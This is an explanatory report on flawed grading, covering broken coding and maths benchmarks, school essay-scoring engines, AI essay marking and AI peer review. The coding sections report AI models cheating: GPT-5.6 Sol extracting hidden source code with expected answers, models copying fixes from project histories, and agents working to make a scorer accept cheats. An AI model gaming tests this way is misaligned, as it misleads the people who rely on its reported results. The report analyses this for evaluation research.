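In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how OpenAI used an automated filter to flag 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher, who made the final decision, marked 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review led to 249 being marked as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

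The filter screened all 731 tasks, so this estimate covers the benchmark much better than the 59.4% figure covers SWE-bench Verified. It probably still misses some flaws, because neither review examined the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag.

Models can pass some of the 249 tasks that the engineers called broken. The other tasks make up only 66% of the benchmark, but the best model scored 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, so at least 105 of its successes were among the 249. Some of these tasks had tests that would accept an incomplete fix. The engineers chose this fault most often for about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), so it can't account for all 105. The model may have guessed or remembered what the other tests required.

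Cheating is another possible explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

OpenAI's own AI agents did much of the checking, and its models also compete on this benchmark. But the withdrawal was embarrassing because it came only five months after the recommendation, and an outside check gave a similar result. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one person's audit of the full set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. If tasks with overly lenient tests are left out, OpenAI's two reviews give about 23% and 25%, close to the top of that range.

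### The answer key in FrontierMath

Mathematics problems should be easier to grade, because each has a definite answer. Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark contains original problems that typically take a specialist hours to solve. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and the grader checks that answer against a key. This requires no AI judge, but the key or the question may be wrong.

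Epoch AI began an AI-assisted review of FrontierMath in spring 2026. In May, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked the results, Epoch AI released a new version on June 12. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the problems. Of the original 350, Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12.

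This figure describes the whole benchmark, because the review wasn't limited to problems that models had failed. Errors were no more common in the hardest group (19 of 50 problems, or 38%) than in the rest (128 of 300, or about 43%).

An error in a problem can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* mentions a public problem whose text contained a mistake. Several models correctly answered the question as printed, but its author had meant to ask a different one. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's posts, scores rose after the audit's corrections while the ranking stayed much the same. This is consistent with the errors having affected most models about equally.

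Epoch AI had a reputation to protect when it audited its own benchmark, and the 42% error rate reflected badly on it. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which may give it an advantage over its competitors that correcting the answer key doesn't remove.

### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

These audits mostly looked for graders that reject good work (low sensitivity). METR studied the opposite error by asking four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers worked on three of the benchmark's 12 projects and weren't told who or what had written each patch.

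Human reviewers aren't consistent either. METR included 47 of the original human patches in the review, which the projects had accepted years earlier, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower than the test scores. METR's averages imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of problems, while maintainers would have accepted about 23% of the patches, or 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

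Only some of these are grading errors. Some patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and the tests should have caught them. The maintainers rejected others because the code was messy or didn't follow the project's conventions, which the tests weren't meant to check. In both cases, a reader who takes a SWE-bench score as the share of problems an agent can fix acceptably will overestimate the agent.

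The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. They would have accepted a failed patch for only one of the 27. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI checked whether a test could reject a correct patch, not whether it had. An agent can fail an unfair test with a patch that is wrong anyway. METR's sample was also very small and not random.

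METR converted both sets of results into time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. The calculation fits a curve to successes and failures on tasks of different lengths:

P(success) = σ(b · (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. As before, σ turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%.

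| Model | Test-passing patches reviewed | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

GPT-5 is close to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and far ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet when graded by tests, but level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet when graded by maintainers, partly because its code was less tidy than that of the Anthropic models. The exact order is unreliable because SWE-bench problems cover a narrow range of lengths and the short horizons are extrapolations. METR considers the gap between the two columns, which is large for four of the five models, the most robust part of this analysis.

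The study has other limits. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer normally revises a patch after comments. Better instructions might fix many of the style problems. The newest model tested was from 2025, so current models may do better.

### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its own set of tasks. The set has more than 100 coding tasks, which take a person from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software.

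METR (2026) defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon depends on how METR counts those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
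| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting cheating as failure shows how often Sol completes the work honestly, which is what most users need to know. But it can underestimate Sol's ability, because Sol may have cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly. Any cheating that METR missed still counts as a success and makes the time horizon too long.

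Counting cheating as success is more obviously flawed, because finding the expected answer in a hidden file is little evidence that a model could write the program.

Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating changes which tasks remain. If a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, most of the remaining attempts will be ones that went well, and the estimate will be too high. For Sol, leaving them out also meant there was no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the calculation. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, so the 71-hour figure provides very little information.

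The figures are so far apart because the horizon is very sensitive to results on the longest tasks. If b is 0.5 and a model solves 55% of eight-hour tasks, the formula gives a horizon of about 11 hours. If counting the cheating differently raises the success rate to 75%, the horizon becomes about 37 hours, and at 90% it is about 168 hours. The last two figures are well beyond the length of any task in the set, so they depend on the curve keeping the same shape at lengths where there are no tasks to test it.

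The choice also affects comparisons between models. At 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer, and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6. Because Sol cheated unusually often, a lenient rule would help it more than models that cheated less.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, Sol's developer, to conclude that Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

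Closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks would give a better estimate than any rule for counting the old attempts. Epoch AI already takes some precautions, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. It blocks internet access and deletes the record of later changes to each project so that a model can't look up the human fix.

Such precautions work only against cheats the testers have thought of. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) that agents in an OpenAI security test put sustained effort into getting the automatic scorer to accept cheating. People therefore need to read a sample of the successful attempts as well as the failures, because a cheat that works is scored as a success.

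## Texas and Massachusetts: machine-scored school essays and the demand for human rescoring

Texas and Massachusetts use computer programs to score most essays on their state school tests, and people check a sample. In Texas, the scores help decide which students take remedial classes and what grade the state gives each school. In both states, schools that questioned the scores found errors that the official checks had missed.

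### How an essay-scoring engine works

An essay-scoring engine is a program that predicts the score a person would give. Texas has used one since December 2023 for its STAAR tests (State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness). In October 2026 KSAT reported that state officials stress that the engine differs from generative AI such as ChatGPT. They are right, because the engine assigns scores without writing text, which makes it an automated grader but not an AI judge.

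The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the reading tests, explains the method. It describes an engine built by Cambium Assessment and relies on Cambium's own analysis, so it isn't an independent check. Two people normally score an essay from 0 to 3 for its ideas and from 0 to 2 for conventions such as grammar. The two readers' scores are added together, for a maximum of ten points. The engine imitates this process:

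1. People score thousands of answers to one question.
2. The program measures features of each answer, including its spelling, sentence variety, paragraphing and meaning.
3. For ideas and for conventions, one statistical model learns to predict the first reader's score and another learns to predict the second reader's.
4. For a new essay, each model gives a probability for every possible score. The program works out the probability of each total and picks the most likely one.

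Suppose the first model gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for scores of 0, 1 and 2, and the second gives 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The probability that the scores add up to 2 is

P(total = 2) = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.39

A total of 3 has a probability of 0.33 and every other total is less likely, so the essay gets 2. Another model estimates how likely the engine's score is to match a person's.

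Officials also say that the engine doesn't learn from one answer to the next. But in 2024 the agency retrained it on a batch of that spring's human-scored answers and then rescored everything. The engine can therefore pick up any leniency or bias that the human scorers share.

### Which essays people read

The spring 2024 reading tests produced 9.69 million written answers, two short ones and an essay from most pupils. The engine scored all of them, but people gave the final score on 28.2%. For essays alone the share was 29.2%, for one of these reasons:

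- Random checks covered 9.0% of essays.
- Unusual text or scores accounted for 3.7%, such as an essay full of unfamiliar words or a very short one with a high score.
- Low confidence accounted for 16.5%. The original and retrained versions of the engine each flagged the tenth of answers they were least sure of, and the two groups only partly overlapped.

Some of the weakest essays get an automatic zero without a person reading them. The program gives this score when an essay has eight words or fewer or copies at least 80% of its text from the test. These and similar rules gave a zero to about 10% of essays in 2024, and to nearly 16% in third grade. The random check doesn't cover these zeros, so it can't show whether the rules are fair.

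The next table shows how often two scores for the same answer matched exactly. The essay figures are averages across grades, with ideas and conventions compared separately.

| Comparison | Random sample | Low-confidence sample |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers, two people | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| Short answers, engine and person | 87.1% | 72.5% |
| Essays, two people | 66.5% | 54.9% |
| Essays, engine and person | 68.5% | 53.8% |

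In the random sample, the engine's scores matched a human scorer's slightly more often than a second human scorer's did. The sample includes some answers used to retrain the engine, which may slightly inflate its agreement rate.

Average scores can show bias that agreement alone can miss. According to the report, the engine gave essays in the random sample an average of 4.26 points out of ten, and people gave them 4.22. In every grade, the engine also gave fewer zeros for ideas than people did. This is evidence against the complaint that the engine was too harsh, at least by spring 2024, although the comparison leaves out the automatic zeros.

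Answers that the engine scores with low confidence are hard for people to score too. On essays, the engine agreed with a human scorer almost as often as two human scorers agreed with each other, but its average score could be quite different from theirs. For example, it gave ninth-graders' low-confidence essays an average of 1.83 out of 4 for conventions, while people gave them 2.27. Having people score these essays removes that bias, but individual scores are still not very certain.

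### What 64,489 requests show

Schools and parents can ask for a person to rescore a test. Requests for the reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. According to KSAT, the 2026 reviews raised more than 13,300 scores. The engine had originally assigned 58% of those scores, and human scorers had assigned the other 42%.

About one request in five therefore succeeded. The rate could be lower, because the 13,300 may include some of the essays that the state rescores without a request. In 2025 the success rate was 28%. The rate would be expected to fall if schools challenged the most doubtful scores first and then moved on to weaker cases.

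The agency also points out that the scores of fewer than 0.5% of all written answers changed. This is not an error rate, because schools challenged only about 2% of the 3.2 million tests. Many of the other tests might also have gained points if someone had rescored them.

People score roughly a quarter of the answers but gave 42% of the scores that were later raised, so a human score was about twice as likely to rise as a machine score. People get the essays that are hard for the engine to score, so this difference doesn't show that they are worse at scoring. Two people disagree on about 45% of the scores for those essays, compared with about 33% in a random sample.

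Schools also choose which tests to challenge. A fair comparison would need the number of rescoring requests for human-scored and machine-scored tests, which the state could publish. If people had originally scored 42% of the challenged tests, their scores would have been raised at the same rate as the engine's. If they had scored 25%, the rate would have been about twice the engine's.

Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the growth in requests to greater awareness among school districts. Rachel White, an education professor at the University of Texas at Austin, sees it as a sign that teachers increasingly disagree with the scores. Both may be right, but the number of requests is weak evidence about accuracy because schools have a strong incentive to request rescores. The state charges $50 for a rescore only if the score stays the same. Dallas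 submitted more than 5,100 reading tests in 2026 and 34% of them gained points, so it paid roughly $100 in fees for each higher score. The district estimates that the rescores it requested and the automatic rescoring improved the ratings of five schools.

The stakes can be higher for pupils than for the school. News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that 22 of 59 tests from one Dallas high school gained points after rescoring and that seven pupils went from failing to passing. One of them could stay in an athletics class with the basketball team. The principal doubted that many parents at his school, where most families have low incomes, would risk $50 on a rescore.

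### Scores that can only go up

The agency allows a review to raise a score or leave it unchanged, but not to lower it. Even an unbiased scorer would therefore appear to make errors only by scoring too low.

In the 2024 random sample, the engine's total for ideas differed from the human total on about 46% of essays. If people gave the higher score in half of those cases, a second reading would raise about 23% of essays chosen at random. That is close to the 2026 success rate of one in five, although the rescorers may have used different standards and the tests also include short answers. The 2026 rate is therefore compatible with an unbiased engine, but it also means that many individual scores depend on which person or machine reads the essay.

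School districts that sued the state used the rescoring results as evidence against the engine. In July 2025 a Texas court rejected their argument, saying that a rescore shows whether the machine and a person agreed but not which of them was right. That is reasonable for a single essay, but a consistent gap between the engine's scores and those of careful human readers across thousands of randomly chosen essays would be good evidence of bias. The state already collects this kind of data, which is a much better test of the engine than the appeals are.

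About 70% of the third-grade tests submitted for rescoring across Texas in 2025 gained points, as did 85% of those from Dallas. Nearly 40% of the Dallas tests rose by at least four points out of ten. In the 2024 random sample, the engine and human scorers differed by two points or more on only about 7% of third-grade essays, both for ideas and for conventions. The agency says that all scoring of writing varies and that districts send in tests with a reasonable chance of improvement. This could explain the overall statewide rate of 28%, but the third-grade changes are large enough to suggest a particular problem with those scores. The problem might have been in the engine, the human scoring or the instructions for that question.

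In December 2025, Texas began automatically rescoring the essays of pupils who were one point short of the next performance level, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. These rescores are free, which helps pupils whose schools wouldn't have paid for them. From the 2027–28 school year, House Bill 8 will require people to rescore certain reading tests.

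But the policy also raises the results. Suppose 1,000 pupils miss a level by one point and another 1,000 only just reach it. If a second reader would move 20% of each group across the line, rescoring both groups would leave the number who reach the level unchanged. Rescoring only the first group adds 200 pupils. The best-of-many problem on Chatbot Arena has the same cause, since both processes replace unlucky scores but leave lucky ones in the published results. It may still be right to give pupils the benefit of the doubt, but the state should then allow for the increase when it compares schools or years.

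Scoring errors also occur outside the essay-scoring engine. In September 2026 a separate review gave extra credit to about 27,200 pupils for answers of a number, word or short phrase, about twice as many pupils as the year's rescoring requests helped. Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports that the engine had scored none of these answers. The agency's example was a pupil who wrote "ferst" when the right answer was "first". The problem resembles the narrow software tests in SWE-bench, where a fixed rule rejects an answer that a person would accept.

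### The Massachusetts error

Massachusetts also trains its engine on thousands of human-scored essays and sends any essay the engine can't score to a person. *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, from the state's education department (DESE), describes two levels of checking. In grades 3 to 8, the engine scores the essays and people re-read 10% of them. In grade 10, the engine and a person each score every essay.

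In summer 2025 a technical fault led to wrong scores on about 1,400 of 750,000 MCAS essays, or 0.19%. A teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that pupils' scores didn't match their writing and reported it in mid-July. An assistant superintendent then rescored three of the essays. Two scores were off by one or two points, and she gave a 6 to the third essay, which had received 0 out of 7. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that the state had fixed the problem by early August.

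The department said the fault affected an average of one or two pupils in each of 145 districts. That average is inconsistent with the other figures, because 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten per district.

If the re-read essays were a random tenth and all the errors were in grades 3 to 8, people should have re-read about 140 of the 1,400 wrongly scored essays, and the chance that they re-read none of them is practically zero. Yet the department says it learned of the fault during the period when districts can report problems, and nothing in its account suggests that the re-reading caught any of the errors.

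How the state used the human scores may explain this. A tenth of 750,000 is 75,000 essays, and 140 bad scores among them would lower the agreement rate by less than 0.2 percentage points, far less than ordinary disagreement, which affected about a third of human essay scores in Texas. An average can therefore look normal while a few pupils lose nearly all their points. Alternatively, the re-reading may have happened before the fault, or it may not have been random.

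Checking for large gaps between the human and machine scores on individual essays would have worked better. If a person gives an essay a 6 and the engine gives it a 0, someone should investigate immediately, whatever the average is. If people score a random tenth of the essays, and a fault affects 22 essays, there is a 90% chance that a person will read at least one of those 22.

Even then, most of the affected pupils would depend on the state tracing the fault to their essays. Any one essay has a 90% chance of going unread by a person, and the chance that nobody would re-read any of the three Lowell essays was about 73%. The assistant superintendent suggested that 10% may not be enough for such important scores. Doubling the sample to 20% would help, but four essays in five would still go unread. A random sample is better for estimating the overall error rate than for protecting each pupil.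 A person also scores every grade 10 essay, so large errors there should be much easier to find.

### Marks pulled toward the middle

The state engines are trained on thousands of human scores for the same question. Universities have also tested general-purpose language models, which have had no such training but can mark an essay from written instructions alone. OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, a Cambridge-led report from May 2026, tested Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 761 psychology essays. The essays came from 125 volunteers at three British universities and already had official marks from human examiners.

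The researchers tried 27 kinds of prompt with each model, varying how much of the marking guide the prompt included, whether it described the usual spread of marks, and whether it required the model to assess separate qualities before giving a mark. They used about a fifth of the essays to choose the best prompt for each model, then combined the three models' marks. The table compares the combined marks with the official ones. A band is a British degree class, such as a First (usually 70 or above) or an Upper Second (60 to 69). Kappa is weighted to penalise large disagreements more.

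| University | Same band | Average difference | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 points | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 points | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 points | 0.33 |

These results are probably slightly too favourable, because they include the essays used to choose the prompts. At Cambridge, the kappa was close to what the researchers would expect between two human markers. The much weaker result at Manchester Metropolitan shows why a university shouldn't rely on another university's test.

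All three models gave marks that were too close to the middle. They marked strong essays too low and weak ones too high, even when the prompt warned them about this. The spread of the AI marks ranged from 47% of the human spread, for Gemini at Cambridge, to 82%, for Claude at Nottingham. A simple formula shows the effect:

AI mark = c + k × (human mark − c)

Here c is the mark at which the AI and people agree, and k is the fraction of each essay's difference from c that remains in the AI's mark. With c = 60 and k = 0.6, an essay that deserves 75 gets 69 and misses a First. An essay that deserves 38, a fail at most British universities, gets about 47 and passes.

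A university could stretch the marks back out, but this would also magnify the AI's mistakes. It would not fix the order of the essays either. The correlation between the human and AI rankings was only 0.65 at Cambridge and 0.36 at Manchester Metropolitan.

Texas's engine hardly bunched its marks together. On random essays, the spread of its scores for ideas was about 98% of the human spread, falling to 82% on low-confidence essays. Training on human-scored answers to the same question probably helps, because it gives the engine examples of very good and very bad answers. The drop on low-confidence essays also suggests that marks bunch together because a grader that can't tell how good an essay is makes smaller errors on average by staying near the typical mark.

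The university models also gave higher marks to longer essays and to those with more varied vocabulary or complex sentences. These effects were small to medium, while the same features were almost unrelated to the human marks. OPRAISE didn't add words to essays and mark them again, so its results don't prove that a student could gain marks by padding.

When the models marked 100 essays again over five days, Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%, so inconsistency was not the problem. The models also agreed with one another more than with the human examiners, so combining their marks couldn't remove the errors they shared.

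### Fifty bioscience essays

A smaller study, *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026), found even stronger bunching. Two versions of ChatGPT used the marking guide to mark 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria. The study tested four conditions: a new chat for each essay, one chat for all the essays, examples of human marks provided beforehand, and the same examples with the markers' comments.

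People gave the essays an average of 66.1. ChatGPT's averages ranged from 3.6 points lower to 7.3 points higher, depending on the version and condition, and most were higher. Its marks for individual essays differed much more, from 24 points below the human mark to 21 above. Showing ChatGPT examples of human marks helped only modestly and inconsistently. Marking all the essays in one chat without examples gave the highest averages and the narrowest spread.

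In the study's statistical model, ChatGPT would give an essay that people marked at 50 about 16 points more, and one they marked at 80 about 13 points less. The two essays would then score roughly 66 and 67, although their human marks are 30 points apart. Kay and colleagues say that ChatGPT may still broadly tell better essays from weaker ones, but these figures offer little support for that.

Some of the gap may come from the human marks, since only one person marked each essay. An essay with a mark of 80 may be very good, or its marker may have been generous, in which case a second person would probably give it less. This is more likely because the study included more essays with very high and very low marks than a random sample would have. Kay and colleagues suggest comparing the AI with a mark agreed by several people. If a second human marker also pulled the extreme marks toward the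 middle, the AI would be responsible only for the difference between that effect and ChatGPT's. The two ChatGPT versions they tested are no longer current.

Language models might still help to check human marking. The OPRAISE team suggests that a large gap between the AI and human marks could flag an essay for another human reading (University of Cambridge, 2026). But if AI marks bunch together, the largest gaps will often be on the best and worst essays, even when the human mark is right. A university could allow for this by working out the AI mark it would expect for each human mark and flagging the essays whose AI marks are furthest from it.

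## AAAI-26 and ICLR 2026: what AI reviews of scientific papers get right and wrong

Research papers are harder to judge than exam essays, which examiners can mark from a shared guide, because each paper is meant to do something new and experts often disagree about whether it succeeds. In peer review, several researchers read a submitted paper, report on its strengths and weaknesses and usually give it a score. At a large AI conference, a senior researcher called an area chair then weighs the reviews and recommends accepting or rejecting the paper.

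These conferences are running short of reviewers. AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before. It recruited a reviewing committee of over 28,000 people, and its organisers openly gave every paper in full review an AI review, with checks. At ICLR 2026, the International Conference on Learning Representations, thousands of AI reviews apparently came from individual reviewers who chose their own models and instructions.

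### How the AAAI-26 system worked

In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe the AAAI-26 pilot, which they ran. Each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly marked AI review and at least two human reviews. The AI review did not replace any human reviewer. It gave no score and recommended no decision, so a lenient or harsh model couldn't shift a paper's average score.

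Simply asking a language model to review a paper tends to give poor results, so the organisers divided the job into stages:

1. A program converts the paper from PDF to text. In early trials, the model had misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF.
2. OpenAI's GPT-5 examines the paper five times, looking at its story (the problem and the claimed contribution), presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It can run code to check the experiments and the mathematics, and it can search the web for related work.
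3. GPT-5 combines its findings into a draft review.
4. It rereads the draft against the paper, looks for mistaken or unsupported claims, and writes a final version.
5. A smaller model flags reviews that may be offensive, biased or incomplete, or that may reveal the authors' names. People then inspect the flagged reviews.

The whole batch took less than 24 hours and cost under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

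Invented references, a common fault in AI writing, were rare in these reviews. A checking tool flagged ten of 1,356 references from 100 of the reviews as doubtful. The organisers looked up those ten and found only one mistake, a real paper credited to the wrong venue.

### What authors and reviewers thought

The organisers invited authors and committee members to rate both kinds of review and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with a series of statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. The table shows the five largest advantages and all three disadvantages.

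| Criterion | AI advantage, in points |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the reader hadn't considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

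Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. In the written comments, the most common complaint about the pilot was that AI reviews were poor at judging a paper's novelty and importance.

The survey was voluntary, so the people who answered may have had stronger opinions than those who didn't. Authors returned only 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, so they rated at most 2.5% of them. Everyone also knew which reviews came from the AI. The AI gave no scores, so authors couldn't blame it for a low one, and that may have made them like it more.

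The pooled averages also mix authors and committee members in different proportions. Committee members supplied 71% of the responses about AI reviews but only 35% of those about human reviews. Suppose that authors gave every review a 0 and committee members gave every review a 1, whoever had written it. AI reviews would then average 0.71 and human reviews 0.35, even though neither group rated them differently. Comparing the ratings separately for authors and committee members avoids this problem. Biswas and colleagues did this and found that authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, so the committee's ratings are the more cautious guide.

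### Errors planted in papers

A survey records opinions, so the organisers also tested whether the system could find known errors. They took 120 papers from the previous year's conference and had GPT-5.4 make 783 damaging changes, one at a time. One kind of change removed a comparison that the paper needed to support its claim. The full system then reviewed each altered paper, and so did GPT-5 with a single prompt. An AI judge decided whether each review had identified the planted error.

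| Type of error | Number planted | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Experiments | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

The staged system clearly did better, but its final reviews left out some of the errors it had found. Its significance stage caught 53% of the significance errors, while the final reviews mentioned only 45%.

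The test counts how many planted errors a reviewer finds but ignores false alarms, so a reviewer who objected to every sentence would score 100%. Survey respondents also complained about trivial objections.

Some of the planted errors were also trivial. Two people independently checked 35 of them. They agreed that 22 were worth raising in a review and that nine were too minor, and they disagreed about the other four. Both accepted six of the seven correctness errors, the highest rate for any category, but only three of the seven significance errors. The 76% for correctness is therefore probably the most meaningful figure in the table. The AI judge looks more reliable than the planted errors, since human checkers upheld 39 of the 40 verdicts they checked.

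The experiment is good evidence for using stages instead of a single prompt, but no human reviewers read the altered papers, so it can't show whether the system finds more errors than a person would.

### AI reviews at ICLR 2026

ICLR 2026 had no official AI reviewer like AAAI's. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) examined all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 ICLR papers. A detector from the company Pangram had labelled 15,899 of the reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated.

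Reviewers could use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result, so the 21% does not measure rule violations. After complaints about poor reviews, ICLR announced that it would use detectors only to pick out suspicious cases, which area chairs would then check. Reviewers who had posted false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected.

Baumann and colleagues checked the labels against 58 reviews that authors had accused of being AI-generated. The detector had flagged 50 of them. This suggests that it catches most blatant cases, but it doesn't show how often it wrongly flags a human review. An earlier test on ICLR 2022 reviews, written before ChatGPT existed, found almost no false alarms.

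### How alike AI reviews are

One reason to ask several people to review a paper is that they notice different things. To see whether AI reviews have the same variety, Baumann and colleagues used a program that turns each review into a long list of numbers representing its meaning. They compared two lists, a and b, with the formula

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, and the bottom adjusts for the size of the lists. Identical reviews score 1, and reviews with nothing in common score about 0.

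At ICLR, AI reviews of different papers were slightly more alike than other reviews were, with an average similarity of 0.486 against 0.467. The difference is fairly small, at about 0.29 standard deviations, and it halves to 0.14 among reviews of similar length. Formulaic summaries alone don't explain the difference, since it grows slightly when only the weaknesses and questions are compared.

The effect was much larger in a simulation in which Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 ICLR papers using one fixed prompt. The similarity between reviews of different papers was 0.646 for GPT, 0.553 for Claude and 0.470 for people. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers. In the AI reviews that people posted at ICLR, the most common phrase appeared in only 0.8% of reviews.

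The fixed prompt probably explains much of this gap, because real reviewers use different models and instructions. AAAI ran one system on every paper, which is closer to the simulation. Its AI reviews might therefore be more repetitive than ICLR's, even though the AAAI system was more carefully built. But similarly worded reviews can make different criticisms, and nobody has yet counted how many distinct problems each kind of review finds.

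### Generous scores

The simulated reviewers also gave the 60 papers higher scores than people did. GPT averaged 7.3 out of 10 and Claude 6.1, while people averaged 4.3. On ICLR's scale, a 6 means slightly above the acceptance threshold. Instructing the models to keep extremely high standards and accept only the best papers wasn't enough to make them strict.

Verma (2026) reports a similar result in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* He had six OpenAI models review 137 papers from a 2017 language-processing conference. Four of the models accepted nearly all the papers. The other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two thirds.

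Verma contrasts these rates with the conference's acceptance rate of less than 25%. A fairer comparison would use the share of these 137 papers that the conference accepted, which could be higher. If that share were two thirds, o3 and GPT-5 would have accepted about the right proportion overall. The four models that accepted almost everything would be too lenient on any ordinary mix of papers.

A conference could correct for general leniency by accepting only the highest-scoring papers, so it matters more whether the AI ranks papers sensibly. In the simulation, AI scores had a correlation of 0.15 with individual human scores and 0.49 with each other. The correlation between two human reviewers of the same paper was 0.14 in the sample and 0.18 across the whole conference. By this measure, an AI reviewer predicts a person's score about as well as another person does.

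A standard correction for noise gives a better idea of how far the two groups agree. It divides the correlation between the groups by the level that noise alone would allow:

0.15 / √(0.49 × 0.14) ≈ 0.57

The result estimates the correlation between the shared opinion of AI reviewers and that of human reviewers. It may be too low, because the 0.15 pools two models with different average scores. Measured separately, GPT's correlation with people was 0.26 and Claude's was 0.12, and using their average raises the estimate to about 0.73. Sixty papers are too few to choose between these estimates, but both are well below 1. The AI reviewers therefore seem to agree partly on things that people don't see or don't value. Nobody can tell from the scores alone whether those things are real merits or shared biases.

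### Predicting which papers get in

Baumann and colleagues also used AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well the scores from real ICLR reviews predicted the final decisions. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher average score than a randomly chosen rejected paper, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Papers | Human reviews | AI reviews | All reviews together |
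|---|---|---|---|
| 8,015 with at least one review of each kind | 0.822 | 0.710 | 0.884 |
| 1,850 with at least two of each kind | 0.798 | 0.751 | 0.879 |

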